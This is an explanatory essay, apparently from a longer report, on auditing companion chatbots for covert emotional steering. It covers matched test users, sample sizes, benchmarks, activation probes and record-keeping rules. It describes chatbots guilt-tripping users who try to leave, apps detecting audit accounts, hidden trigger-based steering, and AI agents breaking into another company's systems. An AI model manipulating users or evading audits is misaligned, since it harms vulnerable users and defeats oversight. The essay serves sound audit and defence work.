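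To look for emotional steering, the auditor needs pairs of test users who differ in only one respect.

| The one difference | What stays the same | A suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| One user is lonely, the other mentions friends | Age, interests, length of chat | The lonely user hears that the chatbot needs her |
| One says goodbye, the other keeps talking | Everything up to that message | Guilt or pressure after the goodbye |
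| One asks how to cancel, the other how to change a payment card | Subscription and chat history | Warmer or needier replies to the first |

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a similar design. The researchers write the personas in advance from survey data, and an AI model plays them. They compare results only within the same persona, so any unnatural chattiness in the model affects both sides of the comparison.

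The auditor should score warmth, guilt and pressure separately. A lonely person may well deserve a warmer reply, so a difference in warmth is weak evidence of steering. Making someone feel guilty about cancelling is stronger evidence, because it is much harder to think of a kind reason for doing so.

She then has to decide how many conversations to hold. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of manipulative replies in the two groups, the number needed in each group is about

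n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

In their farewell audit, De Freitas and colleagues found that about 37% of the commercial apps' farewells were manipulative. An auditor needs about 35 conversations per group to tell that rate from 10%, but about 710 to tell it from 30%, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 conversations for each app. With that many per group, an auditor could reliably tell 37% from about 24%.

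These figures assume the auditor makes only one comparison. Comparing three pairs of users on three scores takes nine comparisons, and if those were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would exceed one in three. The auditor should therefore state her main comparison before she starts.

Even a clear result doesn't show which technique the company used, since a system prompt could produce the same replies as a vector.

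### Bad scores and tests that companies recognise

Scoring errors make real differences harder to detect. If the scorer catches 90% of manipulative replies but also flags 10% of harmless ones, true rates of 37% and 30% appear as 40% and 34%. The auditor then needs about 1,160 conversations per group, instead of 710, to detect the difference.

Scoring errors are a bigger problem if they differ between the groups being compared. A scorer who can see the user's messages might judge the same reply more harshly when the user sounds lonely. The auditor can check for this by pasting identical replies into both kinds of conversation and scoring them again.

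AI scorers are cheap but can disagree about how strictly to score. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play four users who grew more attached to a chatbot over up to 12 exchanges. They tested eight chatbots in 800 conversations, and two AI judges scored every reply. The judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order (correlation 0.98), but they reached different verdicts in 10 of 24 tests of whether a particular kind of emotional pressure changed a chatbot's behaviour. One judge gave the lowest score to 52.4% of replies and the other to 8.9%.

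An AI judge may therefore be good enough to find the worst app in a group, but not to decide whether one app has crossed a legal limit. For that decision, human scorers should check a random sample.

Personalisation causes another problem. De Freitas and colleagues used new accounts or fresh chats, which kept one conversation from affecting the next. It also meant that they couldn't find a chatbot that becomes needier after a month. An auditor needs some accounts that she keeps for weeks, and replies to the same account tend to resemble each other. If she holds m conversations per account and their correlation is r, she needs this many times more conversations:

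1 + (m − 1)r

With ten conversations per account and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so the auditor needs about 1,990 conversations instead of 710, spread over 199 accounts. If a subscription costs $10, the 199 accounts cost $1,990, compared with $7,100 for 710 separate accounts.

A company might also recognise an audit. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and a companion app could similarly steer less when an account looks artificial. New accounts that connect from a data centre and show a steady typing speed would be easy to spot. Auditors can vary these details, or ask real customers to donate their conversations.

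Steering that depends on a trigger is especially easy to miss. An auditor who tests only how a chatbot responds to "cancel" will miss steering that starts only after a failed card payment. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

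### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers have written standard tests, called benchmarks, for manipulative and companion-like behaviour. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts for six kinds of manipulative design. The models showed "user retention" in 77% of the relevant cases. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) extended the test to nearly 40 models and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and found rates of 72% and 75%.

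DarkBench defines user retention as trying to create a sense of friendship, and the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke it, so the figures above don't mean that chatbots try to stop three-quarters of users from leaving. The results also depend heavily on the details of the test. Models presented themselves as human-like in 35% of the relevant DarkBench cases but in only 2 to 4% of those in DarkBench+, which used different prompts, models and judges.

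*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) based its 368 prompts on Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI companions. All four models tested encouraged companionship more than they set limits, and the paper reports that they set fewer limits when users seemed more vulnerable. A single AI judge scored the replies. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes a later study that used three AI judges, and all three gave different answers in only about 1.57% of cases. This suggests the scoring was consistent, although the judges could still share the same mistake.

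These three benchmarks score one reply at a time, so they miss a chatbot that gives in gradually. CoMPASS covers longer conversations. *AI Watchdog* mentions another, ImpactBench, which tries to measure outcomes for people as well as what models write. But it uses simulated users, so it can't observe real effects on people, such as lost sleep.

The bigger limitation for finding emotional steering is that benchmarks usually test a model, not the product built on it. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test chatbot products because companies keep their system prompts private. Steering can be hidden too, so a good score for the ordinary Llama is almost no evidence about a companion app that runs a steered version. An auditor should run the same prompts through the app itself and also record the screen. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five companion apps, found many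 manipulative designs and game-like features in their interfaces, which the chatbots' replies would not reveal.

### Comparing the declared chatbot with the real one

If a company declares its model, system prompt and steering settings, an auditor can build a chatbot from them and compare its replies with the app's. Researchers have developed related methods to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly run a cheaper one.

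*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents the most adaptable of these. For each prompt, the auditor collects one reply from the service and many from her own copy, then ranks the service's reply among them. If the service and the copy are the same, the rank should be random. To look for emotional steering, she could rank the replies by warmth. If half the service's replies ranked in the warmest tenth, the service would almost certainly not match its declaration.

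Other methods are less suitable. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by what they can and can't recall, and found 7 of 28 services inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. A steered model would probably pass this test, because steering for warmth leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for legitimate differences in settings, such as how randomly the software picks words, which shift all the replies together. A constant warmth vector might also shift all the replies together, so the method could mistake it for an ordinary setting.

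An innocent difference in settings could also look like steering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a control for this, in which the model is run with the steering strength at zero to measure how far its replies still differ from the original ones. Any remaining difference comes from the surrounding software. An auditor could run her copy of the model at zero, at the declared strength and at several other strengths, and see which setting produces replies closest to the app's.

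A good match supports the declaration only for the accounts the auditor tested. A mismatch shows that the declaration is wrong or incomplete, but a secret instruction in the system prompt could cause it as easily as a secret steering vector.

An auditor can't reliably detect steering by asking the chatbot about it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best detection rate was 95.5% for concepts not used in the training, with no false alarms on unsteered models. But the company would have to deploy a model trained this way, and the training made models easier to steer on a factual test and more willing to follow harmful requests.

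### Looking inside the company

An auditor with inside access would start with the serving code, the software that runs the model for customers, and check whether anything adds numbers to the activations, at which layer and under what conditions. She can load the stored vectors into her own copy of the model to see what they do, and she should try several strengths because one setting can be misleading. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues found that positive emotions pushed one model's answers on German policy questions to the left and negative ones pushed them to the right. They argue that audits should report the direction of an effect and how it changes with strength.

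Logs of steering strength by user and time are the best evidence of targeting. If the average strength rises in the hour before people cancel, the auditor can tell that something is wrong without reading any messages. The logs also show whether her test accounts got the same settings as similar customers.

Records of product tests can show why a company steered its chatbot's emotions. A note that the team chose a steering strength of 0.5 over 0.3 because more users renewed their subscriptions is much stronger evidence of the company's purpose than any number of affectionate replies from the chatbot.

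Since records can be incomplete, the auditor should also check the live service. She can feed the same text through the service and through an unsteered copy, then subtract one set of activations from the other. With a vector at a single layer, the two sets should match, apart from tiny rounding differences, until that layer. There the difference is

(h + λv) − h = λv

for every token. This reveals the layer and the exact push, whatever the company's documents say. It doesn't separate λ from v, since doubling the vector and halving the strength gives the same result.

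Emotion vectors can also serve as measuring probes. If u is a vector for "loving", the software multiplies each activation by the matching number in u and adds up the results, written h·u. A higher total means that the activations point further in the "loving" direction. Steering changes the reading to

(h + λv)·u = h·u + λ(v·u)

The reading at the steered layer shifts by the same amount whether the user is grieving or asking for a train time. Logging this one number instead of thousands of activations would take a company little storage.

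A high reading alone does not prove steering. When Sofroniew and colleagues tested 12 emotional situations, from a baby's first steps to a break-in, the "loving" reading rose in all of them without steering. Their vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, which may be the user's. A probe can also miss a steering vector if v·u is zero, as it would be for a trait unrelated to the emotion the probe measures. An auditor also can't tell from a reading how the user felt or what the company intended.

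Probes can also work poorly on material unlike their training data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds.

The same researchers tested whether an auditor can tell when a developer swaps a model's real answer for another. Detection stayed at 0.50 when the auditor saw only the answers, however much data or computing power the auditor had, but rose to about 0.69 on average when the auditor saw all the internal activations. The researchers used 1,500 very small models, so the exact figures don't carry over to chatbots. Still, the results are a good reason for auditors to collect activations themselves from the live service, at a time the company doesn't choose.

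### A minimal audit rule

A workable rule could require a company to record five things:

- the model version and system prompt in use
- each steering vector, its layer and the examples used to make it
- the rule that sets the strength
- the strength behind each reply, with the time and a coded user number but no message text
- for every change in tone, the test results and the measure the team hoped to raise

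The last item should apply to any method of changing the tone, including prompts and fine-tuning.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated link between a chatbot's behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it. The company could support this by sending a regulator a daily hash of its records, a short code computed from them that would no longer match if anyone edited them. A matching hash would prove that nobody had changed the records since, but not that they were accurate to begin with, so auditors would still need to compare a sample with the live service.

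An independent auditor should see all the records. The regulator should get her findings and be able to demand the records behind them, and users should be able to see the history of their own settings. The company should not control what the auditor asks. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

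Three findings should trigger a full review:

1. The steering strength depends on signs that a user is leaving, cancelling, about to pay or in distress.
2. Outside tests find clearly more guilt or pressure for one of two matched users.
3. The live service does not match the records.

A review doesn't have to end in a penalty, since a company might have a good reason to make its chatbot calmer with people in distress. One clingy reply shouldn't trigger a review. Nguyen and colleagues take a similar view of interventions, which they want to depend on recurring patterns in users' behaviour rather than isolated signals.

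### Privacy, secrets and small firms

A log of steering strength can be sensitive even if it contains no messages. If the software raises the warmth for users who seem lonely, the log identifies those users. Auditors should work mainly with group averages and open individual records only when a pattern warrants it. If they need conversations, they can follow Nguyen and colleagues, who used models on their own machines to analyse donated chats and sent nothing to outside AI companies.

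Companies have a fair claim to keep their vectors secret, since a competitor could copy one in seconds. But an auditor can inspect a vector on the company's premises without taking a copy. Goyal and colleagues found that extra data can sometimes make up for limited access, though not when they tested for swapped answers. Companies have a weaker claim to hide the purpose of a setting, because the public has a much greater interest in knowing whether a company raised its chatbot's neediness to sell subscriptions.

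Keeping the records would cost little. An app that sends 50 million replies a day and stores 32 bytes for each would produce 1.6 gigabytes of logs a day, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Independent audits cost far more, so a two-person start-up could keep the same records but face an inspection only when something triggered one. A regulator could pay for the outside tests.

The rule should apply to anyone who offers a steered model to others, but not to people who run an open-weight model on their own computers for their own use. They choose the setting themselves, so nobody is steering them in secret. Some services will be anonymous or based abroad, and auditors may only be able to test those from the outside. Regulators could then ask app stores or payment companies to act on the results.

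### Should the rule target steering or its effects?

A ban on steering vectors would be relatively easy to enforce inside a company, because the code either adds a vector or doesn't. But the company could switch to a prompt, fine-tuning or software that picks the neediest-sounding of several replies, and a user trying to cancel would see the same plea to stay. A ban would also stop companies from using a vector to make a chatbot calmer or less clingy.

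A rule aimed at effects avoids both problems, but "effects" can mean either what the chatbot does, such as how often it tries to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, or what happens to people, such as lost sleep or unwanted renewals. Harm to people matters most, but it can take months to appear and is hard to trace to one setting. A chatbot's behaviour is much easier to test before anyone gets hurt, but it is an imperfect guide to harm. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

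The best approach is probably to limit the behaviour, whatever technique produces it, and to use records of steering as evidence. A regulator could limit how often an app responds with guilt or pressure when users try to leave, and test compliance from outside with a few hundred conversations. An app that exceeded the limit would be in breach whether it used a steering vector or a prompt. The steering records would help to show whether the company had done it on purpose, and proof of harm to users could increase the penalty.
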